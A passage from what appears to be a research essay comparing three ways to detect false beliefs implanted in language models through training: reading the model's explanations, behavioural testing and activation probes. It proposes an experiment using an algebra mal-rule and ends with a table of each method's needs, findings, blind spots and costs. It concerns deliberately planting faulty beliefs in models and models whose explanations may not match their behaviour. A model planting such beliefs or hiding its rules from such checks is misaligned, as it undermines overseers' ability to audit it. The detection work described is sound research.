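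The way the facts were implanted also favours explanation. The documents stated each fact thousands of times, so it is not surprising that the models could state it too. But a false belief can form without being stated in anything the learner has read. For example, a pupil who multiplies only the first term in a bracket has probably never read that rule.

Nobody seems to have implanted a mal-rule and compared all three methods on it. Liu and colleagues trained algebra mal-rules into three models, but they judged the results only from the models' solutions. Researchers could compare all three methods by asking each model how to expand a bracket, giving it new equations to solve, and training a probe on its activations just before it expands 3(x + 4) to predict whether it will write 12 or 4. Equations with other numbers would test whether the probe had found the rule. The explanation would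 be the most informative part, because the training data contain faulty working but no statement of the faulty rule, so the model might describe what it does or might give the textbook rule instead.

Until someone runs that experiment, any comparison has to draw on studies of different models and different errors.

| | Reading explanations | Behavioural testing | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A reader who knows the subject and the likely errors | Questions on which the right and wrong ideas give different answers | Access to activations, labelled examples and a property to look for |
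| Finds | Wrong rules that the model states and faulty steps in its working | Where the model fails, how often, and whether a suspected rule predicts its errors | Information inside the model, including some that its answers don't reflect |
| Misses | Errors behind a correct definition, and causes the model doesn't mention | Errors that no question brings out, and differences between causes of the same answer | Errors nobody has thought to label, and whether the model uses what the probe reads |
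| Costs | Almost nothing to produce, but expert time to read and check | Little per question, but careful work to design the questions | Little computing, but expert work on labels, controls and interventions |
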